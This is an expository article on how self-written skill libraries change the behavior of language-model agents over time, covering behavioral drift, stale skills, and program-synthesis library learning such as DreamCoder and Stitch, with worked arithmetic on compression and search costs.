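# How accumulated skill libraries change an agent's behavior over long deployments

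## Self-written skills and the behavior they produce

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads the state of a task, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again until the task is finished. Most agents use a model whose parameters stay fixed after training, so what an agent works out in one session is normally lost when the session ends. Since 2023, researchers and companies have worked around this by letting agents save procedures outside the model. A *skill* is a saved procedure, in code or written instructions, that an agent can reuse on later tasks. An agent's *skill library* is the set of skills it has stored at a given time.

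Research on skill libraries that change over time is recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on them, of which two date from 2023, 19 from 2025, and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish skills from tools, which are single operations with a fixed interface; from plans, which serve one task and then lapse; and from episodic memories, which store what happened. A skill stores how to do something, with some indication of when to use it and when to stop, and it persists. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, point out that when a model revises its own answer, the improvement is lost when the episode ends, whereas changes to the software around the model accumulate indefinitely. An agent can therefore behave differently after six months of use even though its model has not changed.

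### One task through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a new version of a web shop on a staging server, a private copy where the team tests changes. The agent copies the files and restarts the shop, which crashes. It reads the logs and finds that the new version expects a database column that does not exist yet. It runs the script that adds the column and restarts the shop again, and the shop works.

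After the task, the *update rule* runs. This is the procedure that adds, edits, merges or deletes skills, and it is often another call to a language model, with the session record in the prompt and a request to extract whatever is reusable. Here it might produce a page called "deploy to staging" with four steps: copy the files, run the database script, restart, and load the front page to check. Three weeks later, somebody asks the agent to deploy a different service. *Retrieval*, the step that selects which stored skills the agent sees or calls for a given task, returns the page, and the agent runs the database script before it restarts anything. Without the page, it would probably have restarted first, as it did the first time. Running the script first is convenient if the second service works like the shop. But the script could do damage if the service's database belongs to another team,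 and the page contains no warning because the question never came up in the original task.

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a full implementation of this loop in five steps: observe the task, read a skill, act, get feedback, write. After a failure, a language model reviews the record and identifies the skill most responsible, and a second call rewrites that skill's files. If a skill has failed too often over enough uses, the system builds a new one instead of patching it again. The system then checks the change with a generated test case and restores the old version if the test fails. The language model's parameters stay fixed throughout. On two question-answering benchmarks, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, the evolving library raised test accuracy by 13.7 and 20.8 percentage points over a version without skill evolution. However, the judge in the learning loop compares the agent's answer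 with a reference answer, which an agent working in a company seldom has.

### Code skills and written skills

This line of work began with *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which connects GPT-4 to Minecraft and has it propose its own tasks, aiming to discover as many different things as possible. For each task, GPT-4 writes a short program out of *primitives*, the basic operations available before the agent has learned any skill, such as mining a block or crafting an item. The game returns messages and errors, GPT-4 revises the program, and a separate GPT-4 call checks whether the task is complete. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task. A program that passes the check goes into the library, indexed by an embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) of its description. For the next task, the system fetches the five programs whose descriptions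 are closest to the current plan, and GPT-4 can call them inside the new program, so long procedures are built from short ones. Voyager keeps each successful program whole, whereas program-synthesis systems look for shared pieces that reduce the combined length of the library and all past solutions, a process called compression.

Wang and colleagues also ran the agent without its library. The library made almost no difference for early tools: wooden tools took 6 rounds of prompting with it and 7 without, and stone tools took 11 and 9. Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. Only the agent with a library reached diamond tools, in one run out of three. The researchers then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not seen. A diamond pickaxe took 19 rounds on average with the library. Without it, the agent took 36 and succeeded in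 only two of three attempts. They also gave the finished library to AutoGPT, a different agent program running on the same model. AutoGPT had solved none of the four tasks by itself, but with the library it solved three of them at least once. Three runs per condition is thin evidence for any single number, but the AutoGPT result is still the most important because only the library's files moved from one agent to the other.

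Many current agents keep their skills as text instead. Agent Skills' *what are skills* describes an open format that requires only a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. Scripts and reference documents are optional. Anthropic's *Skills overview* describes the same kind of folder for the company's model Claude. According to an engineering post by Anthropic, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its prompt at startup, and it opens the full file only if the skill seems relevant to the task.

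Code skills and written skills affect behavior differently. When an agent calls a code skill, the interpreter executes the same instructions every time, and the model cannot intervene until the function returns. The model interprets a written skill each time it uses it, and may follow it, adapt it, or skip a step. A different model may interpret the same text differently. A developer can run a code skill against a test, but Li observes that a short written lesson can be verified only indirectly, through the success or failure of the tasks that use it. Some skills combine both forms, since a SKILL.md folder can contain scripts, and the text then governs when and how the code runs.

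OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* documentation describes how a personal agent updates the skills it writes for itself. By default, the agent saves a procedure after hard multi-step work that the user is likely to repeat, and patches a skill that misled it. After every ten model iterations, a background review also goes over the conversation and saves anything worth keeping. Changes take effect immediately, but the software first saves the previous version so the user can undo them. A stricter setting saves the background review's changes as drafts that need approval. The library can also change when the agent has learned nothing new, because the software archives any skill that goes unused for 30 days and, once a day, has the model condense one skill that has grown too long.

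Nous Research's *Skills System* describes Hermes, an agent with similar habits. Hermes is prompted to record workflows worth repeating, which in practice include those it found after hitting dead ends or after the user corrected its approach. According to the documentation, skills should give general rules with a short reason rather than log particular incidents. Hermes writes skills freely unless the user turns on an approval gate, and it can modify or delete any skill in its main directory, including the ones it came with.

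### The effective policy

Write L_t for the library after t tasks. The agent then consists of a *base model*, which is the language model considered without any skills, the library L_t, and an update rule U. After each task the rule takes the old library and the record of the task, with whatever feedback came along, and returns the next library:

L_(t+1) = U(L_t, record and feedback from task t)

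Li also treats the library as part of the agent's state and the step from one library to the next as a learning rule. This view is useful because it places the learning in files that people can open.

What the agent does at a given moment depends on the base model, the library and the retrieval rule together. The resulting behavior is the *effective policy*. For a situation x (the request plus everything that has happened so far) and a possible action a, it is

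π_L(a|x) = Σ_R q(R|x,L) π(a|x,R)

Here R is a set of skills that retrieval might select, possibly the empty set. The term q(R|x,L) is the probability that retrieval selects exactly that set from library L, and π(a|x,R) is the probability that the base model takes action a when given those skills. The sum runs over all such sets. *Memento* (2025) gives the formula for single stored cases, and *Memento-Skills* extends it to single skills. Using sets is more general, and it is necessary for Voyager, which puts five programs in each prompt.

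The library affects two terms in the formula. Rewriting a skill changes π(a|x,R), which describes what the model does once it has the skill. Any edit to the library, even to a skill unrelated to the task, can also change q, because skills compete for selection.

A small example with invented numbers isolates the second effect. The web shop's checkout page has broken after the morning's release, and a user asks the agent to fix it. The library holds two relevant skills, "deploy" and "roll back", and retrieval always picks exactly one of them. With "deploy" in the prompt, the model deploys again with probability 0.8 and restores the previous release with probability 0.2. With "roll back" in the prompt the figures are 0.3 and 0.7. At first retrieval picks "deploy" 30% of the time, so that

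P(deploy again) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

P(restore previous release) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55

The agent will more often restore the old release. Then, after some unrelated success, the update rule broadens the one-line description of "deploy" from "publish a new version" to "publish a new version or repair a broken one". The instructions under both headings stay the same, and we may suppose that the model acts on them exactly as before. But retrieval now picks "deploy" 60% of the time:

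P(deploy again) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

P(restore previous release) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40

The most likely action has changed, even though the model and both procedures are the same. With these numbers, the switch happens when retrieval returns "deploy" more than 40% of the time. Real agents face the same situation. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns a repair rule from bugs at the boundaries of a range. A shared memory may later insert that rule into prompts for ordering bugs, where nobody intended it to be used.

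The formula simplifies real systems in two ways. Many systems rank skills by a score and always take the top few, so q puts all its weight on one set, and a tiny change in the scores can replace the whole set. In products that use SKILL.md-style skills, the model also sees the descriptions of skills it never opens. Those descriptions may influence it too, so strictly they should be part of x, which makes x depend on the library.

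An agent's behavior cannot be predicted from its library alone, because π(a|x,R) is specific to a particular model. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that evolving the memory and instructions around a model raised the score of one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, by about 10 points and that of another, Qwen3.6-35B, by 0.3 points.

A change in the effective policy raises three questions. The first is about π_L itself: which commands the agent now runs on given tasks, in what order, and how often it stops to check with the user. The second is how well the new behavior transfers to tasks unlike the ones that produced the skills, since an agent can become quicker and more regular on familiar work but worse at everything else. The third is what the agent appears to pursue. If its skills for ten different jobs all end in "repeat until the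 tests pass", an observer may start to describe it as an agent that aims to pass tests, but whether a library can change goals in any stronger sense needs separate evidence. Success rates are direct evidence about transfer, weaker evidence about the details of conduct, and almost no evidence about goals.

### Behavioral drift and stale skills

*Behavioral drift* is a change in the effective policy between library versions while the base model is fixed. The term covers both gains and losses, so the gains in *Memento-Skills* count as drift. The switch from restoring a release to deploying again is also drift, and whether it is good depends on the organization.

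A *stale skill* is a skill that no longer works because its environment changed, although the skill did not. For example, if the hosting company renames the command that restarts a server, the agent can follow its unchanged "deploy to staging" page as faithfully as before, and the deployment will fail. Li describes how a skill can stay syntactically valid but become operationally wrong when the tools, tasks or software around it change. The agent's behavior need not have drifted, because it would still act the same way in the same situation.

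From the outside, drift and stale skills both look like an agent that used to succeed and now fails. Holding either the environment or the library fixed distinguishes them. If the agent behaves differently with the old and new libraries on the same task in a frozen copy of the old environment, the library has produced drift. If the agent succeeds in the old environment but fails in the new one with the same library, the library contains a stale skill. In practice, staleness can lead to drift, because a good update rule responds to a stale skill by editing the library. Repairing the restart command is itself a small drift, and the same update may include unnecessary edits.

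Published terminology is not settled. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) uses "skill drift" for a library that changes after a model has been trained to work with it. This is distinct from behavioral drift, which is a change in what the agent does. A library can change substantially without affecting behavior, for instance when the update rule merges two pages that retrieval always selected together.

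### How long the experiments last

Most of the experiments are much shorter than the months of work that "long deployment" suggests. In *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build their own libraries, the agent starts without skills and works through 166 tasks. These are divided into 20 families, and the agent solves tasks in sequence only within a family, so each sequence has just eight or nine tasks. Building skills over these sequences raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 62.65% to 71.08%, but the sequences are too short for a library to become crowded or old.

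*VeriHarness* (2026), a system in which a model checks the work of other agents, changed only its skill library over eight or ten rounds. In each round, the best candidate library replaced the current one unless it did worse on a fixed set of development tasks. Scores on held-out tasks still fell in some rounds, so a sensible selection rule does not guarantee steady improvement, even over a short run.

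Some changes in a skill library appear only in long runs. Voyager ran for up to 160 rounds of prompting. *RewardHarness* (2026) followed a library through 77 rounds. Accuracy on validation tasks jumped around rounds 5 to 7, at round 10, and then not again until rounds 58 to 60. The library grew quickly for the first twenty rounds, and between rounds 50 and 60 the system replaced it with a smaller one, which was the most accurate version. An experiment that stopped at round 20 would have captured the library's growth but not the long plateau or the pruning that ended it.

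These counts use different units. A round may be one task, one attempt at writing a program, or a pass over a whole batch of tasks followed by a single edit, so 77 rounds in one paper cannot be compared directly with eight tasks in another. Comparing the products is harder still because some of their rules depend on calendar time. OpenClaw's 30-day limit for unused skills would never apply in a quick run through eight tasks, but over a year of ordinary use it could determine much of what the library contains.

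## How program synthesis learns a library from past solutions

Systems that build new solutions from saved pieces of old ones existed before language-model agents. They come from program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, which is often just a few examples. Given the example of "Alan Turing" becoming "A.T.", a synthesizer looks for a program that also turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." Microsoft Excel includes a feature of this kind.

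Many programs can fit the same examples, including useless ones such as a lookup table whose only entry maps "Alan Turing" to "A.T." Synthesizers therefore favor short programs, which have little room to list answers one by one. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so even a fairly short program can be too hard to find. The usual remedy is a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose primitives suit one kind of task. A DSL for editing text might have primitives that split a string at a space, take its first character and join two strings. A program that turns names into initials then needs only a few calls.

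For a long time, experts had to design domain-specific languages (DSLs) for program synthesis by hand. If they left out an important primitive, some tasks became practically unsolvable, and if they included too many, the search had too many options at every step. In library learning, the system extends its own DSL. It starts with a few primitives, solves what it can, and extracts abstractions (reusable functions) from the solutions.

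### The three phases of DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known system of this kind. It takes a set of primitives and typically 100 to 200 training tasks, then repeats a three-phase cycle.

In the *wake* phase, the library stays fixed and the system searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network, the recognition model, takes a task's examples as input and estimates which library functions a solution is likely to contain. The system runs candidate programs in order from most to least probable under this estimate and keeps up to five that solve each task.

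In the *abstraction* phase, the solutions stay fixed and the library changes. The system rewrites each solution into many equivalent forms, looks for pieces that several solutions share, and adds to the library the piece that shortens the whole collection most. It repeats this until no addition helps. Rewriting is necessary because shared structure is often hidden. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. With only basic recursion available, both programs are long, and the part they share is mixed in with the part that differs. After the right rewriting, both contain the function "map", which applies any operation to each element of a list. There are about 10^14 ways to rewrite the programs in this example. DreamCoder represents them all in a data structure of about a million nodes, which it can build in minutes.

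The *dreaming* phase trains the recognition model. A hundred tasks are too few to train a neural network well, so half of the training data is "fantasies". To make them, the system assembles random programs from the current library, runs them to produce new tasks, and solves those tasks by search. The other half is real tasks the system has already solved. As the library improves, the random programs become more like the ones the domain requires.

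DreamCoder builds new abstractions from those it has already learned. On a set of 109 list-processing tasks, it first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, then used that to find the n-th largest. With this last function, it took less than ten minutes to find a program that sorts a list in five function calls. The same program written in the original primitives has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

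### Why the most probable library is the shortest

The abstraction phase chooses the library L that maximizes

P[L] × Π_x max_ρ P[x|ρ] P[ρ|L]

The product runs over the solved tasks x, and for each task, ρ ranges over the rewritten versions of its solutions. P[L] is the prior probability of the library, which is lower for larger libraries. P[x|ρ] measures how well a program accounts for the task. For a task given by inputs and outputs, it is 1 if the program reproduces every example and 0 otherwise. P[ρ|L] is the probability of the program in the language that L provides, which is higher for shorter programs. Adding an abstraction lowers P[L] but may raise P[ρ|L] for many tasks at once.

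Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, write out the two priors. In slightly simplified notation they are

P[L] ∝ exp(−λ × size of L)

P[ρ|L] = Π_f P[f|L]

where f runs over the functions that the program calls, and λ is a positive constant. Now take the negative logarithm of the whole objective. Logarithms turn products into sums, and −log p falls whenever p rises, so the library that maximizes the objective is the one that minimizes

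λ × (size of L) + Σ_x min_ρ Σ_f −log P[f|L]

The factor P[x|ρ] has disappeared because it is 1 for a program that solves its task, and −log 1 is 0. A program that fails would add an infinite amount. The remaining terms are lengths, because in information theory the ideal code for an item of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the library has 16 equally likely functions, each call takes 4 bits, and a program with five calls takes 20. The first term is the length of the library, and the second is the length of all the solutions written with it. Their total is the *description length*, so with these priors the most probable library is the one with the shortest total description.

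The constant λ weights library code relative to program code. If the two have equal weight, it is enough to count nodes, the individual functions and constants in a program's tree. Counting nodes ignores the slight increase in the bits needed for every other call when an abstraction is added. With 17 equally likely functions instead of 16, a call takes about 4.09 bits instead of 4.

### When an abstraction pays for itself

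Suppose four 10-node programs all contain the same 5-node fragment. Storing the fragment as a function takes 5 nodes. Replacing it with a 1-node call shrinks each program from 10 nodes to 10 − 5 + 1 = 6.

Without the abstraction: 4 × 10 = 40

With the abstraction: 5 + 4 × 6 = 29

If only one program contains the fragment, the abstraction increases the total length, because the rewritten program and the stored function together take 5 + 6 = 11 nodes, while the original program took 10.

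In general, let the fragment have s nodes, let a call cost c nodes, and let the programs use the fragment n times. Written out every time, the fragment takes ns nodes. Stored once and called, it takes s + nc. Storing it is worthwhile if

n > s / (s − c)

provided that s is greater than c. In the example the right side is 5/4, so two uses are enough. A fragment of 2 nodes with calls of 1 node needs three uses. Because c is positive, the right side is always greater than 1, and so a fragment that occurs only once never pays, however long it is. Longer calls raise the threshold quickly: if each call to the 5-node fragment took 4 nodes, because the function needed extra symbols to attach its arguments, it would pay only from the sixth use.

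*Leroy* (Bellur, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2024) tried to extract shared functions from 122 small Python programs from a compiler course, which averaged seven lines each. The tool found six valid functions, each usable in 2.5 places on average. The programs shrank by a factor of 1.04, but the whole collection grew by 1.2% when the functions were included. The tool had to add parameters and return values to make the functions valid in Python, which lengthened both the functions and the calls to them.

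### Compression and solving new tasks

A short total description is useful to a synthesizer only if the library also helps with unseen tasks. Ellis and colleagues tested this on text editing by training DreamCoder on 128 automatically generated tasks and then giving it 108 problems from a 2017 program-synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% after. The best competition entry had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% with the same time and processors. DreamCoder used one learned library for all the problems, whereas the competition supplied a separate hand-made set of primitives for each.

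Ellis and colleagues tested what compression contributed by building versions that stored every solution whole as a new library function, much as Voyager later did with its Minecraft programs. They also tested versions without the dreaming phase, the abstraction phase, or the rewriting. The full system solved the most held-out tasks in every domain. The gap was largest in drawing and in building block towers, where it solved nearly 100% and no alternative exceeded 60%. Extracting the shared parts of solutions therefore worked better than storing them whole, at least for these short programs with exact tests. Deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, also correlated with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence, because the recognition model gets more training over the same cycles in which the library deepens.

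The method needed a lot of computation, typically about a day on 20 to 100 processors for each domain. In one experiment, DreamCoder used about a year of processor time to rediscover the standard functions of functional programming from a minimal subset of 1959 Lisp.

### Stitch: searching for the abstraction directly

DreamCoder's abstraction phase uses most of its computation to rewrite programs before looking for what they share. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool called Stitch that instead starts with the abstraction, building it piece by piece and checking each partial version against the programs.

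One of their examples has three programs that contain these expressions:

3 + (2 + 4) × 2

3 + 4 × (3 + x)

3 + x × (2 + 1)

Stitch starts with an empty pattern, a single hole that matches everything. It fills holes step by step, for example to get "3 + ?" and then "3 + α × β", where α and β are the arguments of the new function. Filling a hole never adds places where the pattern matches, so the combined size of the current matches is an upper limit on what any finished version of the pattern could save. If that limit is below the saving of the best abstraction found so far, Stitch drops the pattern and everything that could be built from it. With this pruning and all its other optimizations switched off, Stitch could not complete the search on any of eight large program collections within 90 minutes and 50 GB of memory.

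Bowers and colleagues compared Stitch with DreamCoder using saved records of DreamCoder's runs in five domains. At each point where DreamCoder had updated its library, Stitch received the same programs and learned the same number of abstractions. In four domains, Stitch always compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder did. In the fifth, lists, it usually did, but it sometimes did worse because it missed higher-order functions, which take other functions as arguments. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, even though it ran on a single thread and DreamCoder had eight processors. It also used less than a hundredth of the memory.

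Most of the missing functions could be recovered. The researchers combined a slower version of Stitch with a single step of DreamCoder's rewriting, and this combination learned all five higher-order functions in their test in 51 minutes. DreamCoder needed four steps of rewriting and 63 hours to learn the same five.

Stitch could also handle collections that were too large for DreamCoder. In eight domains of 250 drawing or tower-building programs each, it learned up to ten abstractions from 80% of the programs. Rewriting the other 20% with these abstractions made them between 2.55 and 11.57 times smaller. Learning took between a quarter of a second and 77 seconds on average, while DreamCoder found no abstractions in several hours with 256 GB of memory. Stitch's abstractions also applied to new programs from the same collection, since the held-out programs compressed nearly as well as the training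 programs in most domains. The largest gap was in bridge-building, where the held-out programs became 3.78 times smaller and the training programs 4.36 times smaller.

### babble: different code with the same meaning

A learner that compares only the text of programs will find no useful shared pattern in 2 + 1 and 1 + 3, even though both add one to a number. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) gives the learner a list of equations for the domain, such as x + y = y + x. The tool uses these equations to generate every equivalent version of the programs and stores them in a compact structure called an e-graph. It then compares pairs of expressions, keeps the parts that match and puts a variable wherever they differ. From 2 + 1 and 3 + 1, it gets X + 1. It ignores patterns that match only once, for the reason given by the break-even formula.

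A small example from the paper shows how much superficial differences between programs can matter. Three drawing programs contained 208 nodes, including a few redundant steps that scaled a shape by a factor of 1. A purely textual learner could reduce them to 72 nodes, counting the library. When the researchers deleted the redundant steps, the programs shrank to 196 nodes, but the same kind of learner could reduce them only to 81, because the unscaled shapes no longer matched the scaled ones. Given one equation, stating that a shape equals itself scaled by 1, babble reduced the shorter programs to 72 nodes.

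Equations also improve compression on a larger scale. A collection of 250 nuts-and-bolts drawings shrank from 19,009 nodes to 2,059 without equations and to 1,744 with them. Furniture drawings shrank from 42,936 nodes to 10,539 without equations and to 9,417 with them. On DreamCoder's benchmarks, babble consistently achieved better compression than DreamCoder and ran 10 to 100 times faster, using one processor core against DreamCoder's eight. A person who knows the domain has to supply the equations. These experiments, like most of those with Stitch, measure program size and do not test whether a synthesizer solves more tasks with the resulting library.

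### Names and descriptions

Compression can also select an abstraction that is too narrow. If the training drawings include many polygons whose sides have length 3, the shortest library may contain a function that fixes the side length at 3 and takes only the number of sides as an argument. A programmer would make the length an argument too. Wong and colleagues proposed that ordinary language could correct this, since people tend to have words for concepts worth reusing. Their system, LAPS, adds short task descriptions such as "large six gon" to DreamCoder. It learns which words go with which functions and favors abstractions that correspond well to words.

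With descriptions available, the share of test tasks solved rose from 33.4% to 54.6% in string editing. Average scores rose from 42.6% to 82.0% in drawing and from 73.9% to 95.9% in reasoning about scenes. Some of this gain came from better search, so the researchers also ran a plain search with each system's best library, without the descriptions or the neural network. LAPS's libraries still solved more, with 33.2% against 27.2% in string editing, 62.2% against 41.4% in drawing, and 93.0% against 53.6% in reasoning about scenes.

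*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) added a large language model, OpenAI's Codex, which writes programs for the tasks. A conventional search looks for solutions that Codex missed. Stitch compresses the solutions into abstractions, and a language model then gives each abstraction a name and a short description, a step called AutoDoc. Stitch is fast enough to rebuild the entire library from the original primitives in every round, so an unhelpful abstraction from an early round can be dropped. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

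| System | String editing | Scene reasoning | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with language guidance | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Language model with unnamed abstractions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model with documented abstractions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

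Surprisingly, a language model that received Stitch's functions, which have labels such as "fn_42", did worse in all three domains than the same model with no library (fourth row). Documenting the functions recovered part of the loss in two domains but none of it in drawing, where some of the descriptions were wrong. One describes a length as doubling when it stays constant.

The full system has the highest averages, but its lead over the third row is half a point or less in two domains. In drawing, the lead is 11 points, with a standard deviation of 22 between runs. The table is therefore weak evidence that a language model with search needs the library. The libraries did better in a second test, in which Grand and colleagues froze them and ran a conventional search with no language model. The search solved 22.0%, 29.1% and 0.9% of the tasks in the three domains with the original primitives,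 and 64.3%, 92.6% and 41.1% with LILO's libraries. The libraries clearly contain useful knowledge about each domain, but a language model can supply much of it without them.

### Library learning in 2025 and 2026

Earlier systems worked mostly with small programs in specialized languages. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied description length to ordinary Python. Its method, Librarian, has a language model propose several ways to move shared code into a library, discards those that fail more tests than the original code, and keeps the one with the shortest description. The description length of a piece of code is −log p, where p is the probability that a second language model assigns to it. By this measure, very short but cryptic code can have a longer description than conventional, readable code.

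On collections of solutions to programming-contest problems, Librarian reduced the description length to 53% of the original, and the share of tests passed rose by about 6 percentage points to 90.7%. Programs called each library function about five times on average, yet 38% of the functions were used only once. The break-even rule would exclude those functions, but they probably remain because Librarian scores each proposed rewrite as a whole, so a rewrite can score well even if it includes a few useless functions. Kovačič and colleagues acknowledge that compression may not correlate with reuse, though in a test on new drawing problems their selection method raised the solve rate from 49.3% to 69.9%.

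When they asked coding agents to do the same work on whole repositories, the description grew in every result they list, to between 1.2 and 9.1 times its original length. Some agents wrote a library, imported it, and then rewrote the same code instead of calling it. These agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, which are well behind the models of late 2026, so the exact figures are out of date. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) measures the downstream result directly. One agent designs a library, other agents write programs with it, and the score depends on whether those programs are correct and how long they are compared with an expert's.

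Other work has changed what a library contains. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) learns entire languages, which may deliberately be less expressive than the language they start from. It proves that some versions of the problem are decidable, meaning an algorithm can always settle them. *VeriBase* (2026) builds libraries for software verification, where a reusable function has limited use without reusable theorems about its behavior. It also describes DreamProver, which applies the wake–sleep cycle to lemmas in mathematical proofs. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) uses the same objective to look for a basic vocabulary of events. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies learners that must form abstractions before they know which tasks will come next.

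### What carries over to language-model agents

The objective can be applied to agents with few changes. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) uses it in an agent that operates websites. The agent proposes a skill only if several similar successful runs support it. After every second round of learning, the system tries to reduce the combined length of all the skills and all past successful runs when written with those skills. It merges skills that behave identically, moves repeated sequences into new shared skills, and removes skills that recent runs have not used. It accepts a change only if the change reduces the combined length without lowering the success rate on a separate set of tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the agent succeeded 42.7% of the time, compared with 31.6% for the best competing method. However, the system also retrains the model after each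 round, so this difference cannot be credited to compression alone.

*Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) measures combinations of skills by the number of bits needed to store them. Each stored combination needs enough bits to name every skill in it and to record its length. With 16 basic skills and combinations of up to eight, for example, each name takes 4 bits and the length takes 3, so a combination of three takes 3 × 4 + 3 = 15 bits. The method weighs these sizes against the average length of successful runs rewritten with the stored combinations.

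Most agent libraries, including those of Voyager, OpenClaw and Hermes, have no explicit objective that penalizes storing a skill. OpenClaw has a 30-day limit on unused skills, but a skill that runs once a month stays in the library whether or not it saves any work. Grand et al. noted in 2023 that agents with long-term memory used various ad hoc rules to decide what to keep. He et al. still describe libraries that only grow and fill up with near-duplicates. The break-even calculation would at least give such agents a reason to wait for a second use before saving anything.

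The guarantees of program synthesis are harder to transfer to agents. When Stitch compresses stored solutions by replacing fragments with calls, the programs still compute exactly what they did before. When an agent merges two pages of written instructions, the model receives a different text and may act differently, even if a person would consider the two versions equivalent. DreamCoder can also check with certainty whether a program reproduces its examples, while an agent may have to learn from a user's silence or another model's opinion. LILO's unnamed functions also show that a shorter solution is not always easier for a language model to write.

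Compression can also remove rare but important instructions. Suppose the "deploy to staging" page gains a warning not to run the database script when another team owns the database. The warning may matter once a year, but it shortens no past solution, so an objective that counts only length would delete it. *SkillZip* (2026), which compresses written skills, therefore adds two constraints that compression in program synthesis does not need. It must keep every unique rule, and it must not merge identical-looking instructions that apply under incompatible conditions.

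## How added skills change which solutions are tried first

Description length measures how compactly a library expresses existing solutions, not how easily a search finds new ones. Adding a skill shortens the solutions that use it, but it also gives the search one more function to try at each step. This enlarges the space the search has to explore to find solutions that don't use the skill.

### Depth against breadth

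Take a system with 10 primitives and a task whose only solution is a sequence of 8 of them. A blind search through all sequences of that length has 10^8 candidates, or 100 million. Now add one skill that performs four of the eight steps in a single call. The solution is 5 steps long, each step has 11 possibilities, and the number of candidates falls to

11^5 = 161,051

which is about 620 times fewer. Another task, whose 8-step solution has no place for the skill, still needs 8 steps, and each of them now has 11 possibilities too:

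11^8 = 214,358,881

That is about 2.1 times the original search.

Suppose the library then grows to 50 skills, and only the original one is any use for the helped task. Its search now has 60^5 = 777,600,000 candidates, about 7.8 times as many as with no library at all. To find where the benefit disappears, let k be the number of skills and set the two searches equal:

(10 + k)^5 = 10^8

10 + k = 10^(8/5) ≈ 39.8

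With 29 skills, the helped task still takes slightly less effort than it did at the start, but with 30 it takes more. By then, the tasks that cannot use any skill take much more effort than they did at the start.

| Skills in the library | Candidates, helped task (5 steps) | Candidates, other tasks (8 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million (8 steps) | 100 million |
| 1 | 0.16 million | 214 million |
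| 29 | 90 million | 5.4 trillion |
| 30 | 102 million | 6.6 trillion |
| 50 | 778 million | 168 trillion |

Even a single skill has to be useful quite often. If a fraction f of all tasks can use it, the average search has

f × 161,051 + (1 − f) × 214,358,881

candidates, and this is below 100 million only if f is greater than about 0.53. The skill must help with more than half of the tasks. Compression asks for much less: a skill that replaces four steps with one call shortens a collection of past solutions from its second use on, however many other tasks the collection contains.

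The two tests disagree because counting nodes leaves out the extra bits in each of the other calls. Those bits total 1.1 over the eight steps here, which is negligible in a description length. But each extra bit doubles the length of a blind search, so 1.1 bits make it 2^1.1, or about 2.1, times as long, which is the factor given earlier.

### From counts to probabilities

Many systems do not search blindly. DreamCoder, for instance, tries the most probable programs first. The trade-off then concerns probability. Let w be the share of the probability that skills hold at each step, and suppose the primitives keep their proportions among themselves. An 8-step solution made only of primitives then has

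(1 − w)^8

times its former probability. If skills hold half of the probability at each step, the solution becomes 2^8 = 256 times less likely. The blind search with one skill is the case w = 1/11, which gives 2.1 again. If the system recognizes that skills are probably irrelevant to the task and gives them only 5%, the solution becomes just 1.5 times less likely. Good estimates therefore let a system keep a large library at little cost, and poor ones make even a small library expensive.

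By the same arithmetic, a library can change behavior without removing any option. Suppose two 8-step programs, X and Y, both reproduce a user's examples but give different results on untested inputs. With 10 equally likely primitives, each program has a probability of 10^-8, so either could be tried first. Then the library gains a skill that contains four of Y's steps, and the skill receives half of the probability, which leaves 5% for each primitive.

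X: 0.05^8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^-11

Y: 0.5 × 0.05^4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^-6

Y is now 80,000 times more probable than X. The search reaches Y first and stops there because Y passes the examples. The system can still express X, but it will almost never return it.

### The utility problem

Researchers ran into this trade-off in the 1980s, with planning programs that learned from their own solutions. In explanation-based learning, a program solves a problem, works out why the solution succeeded, and saves a generalized version. The saved version can be a *macro-operator*, a sequence of steps that the program can later apply as a single step. Chaudhry and Holder give a minimal example in *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*. From the rules "if A and B then C" and "if C then D", the program forms "if A and B then D", which lets it reach D in one step instead of two.

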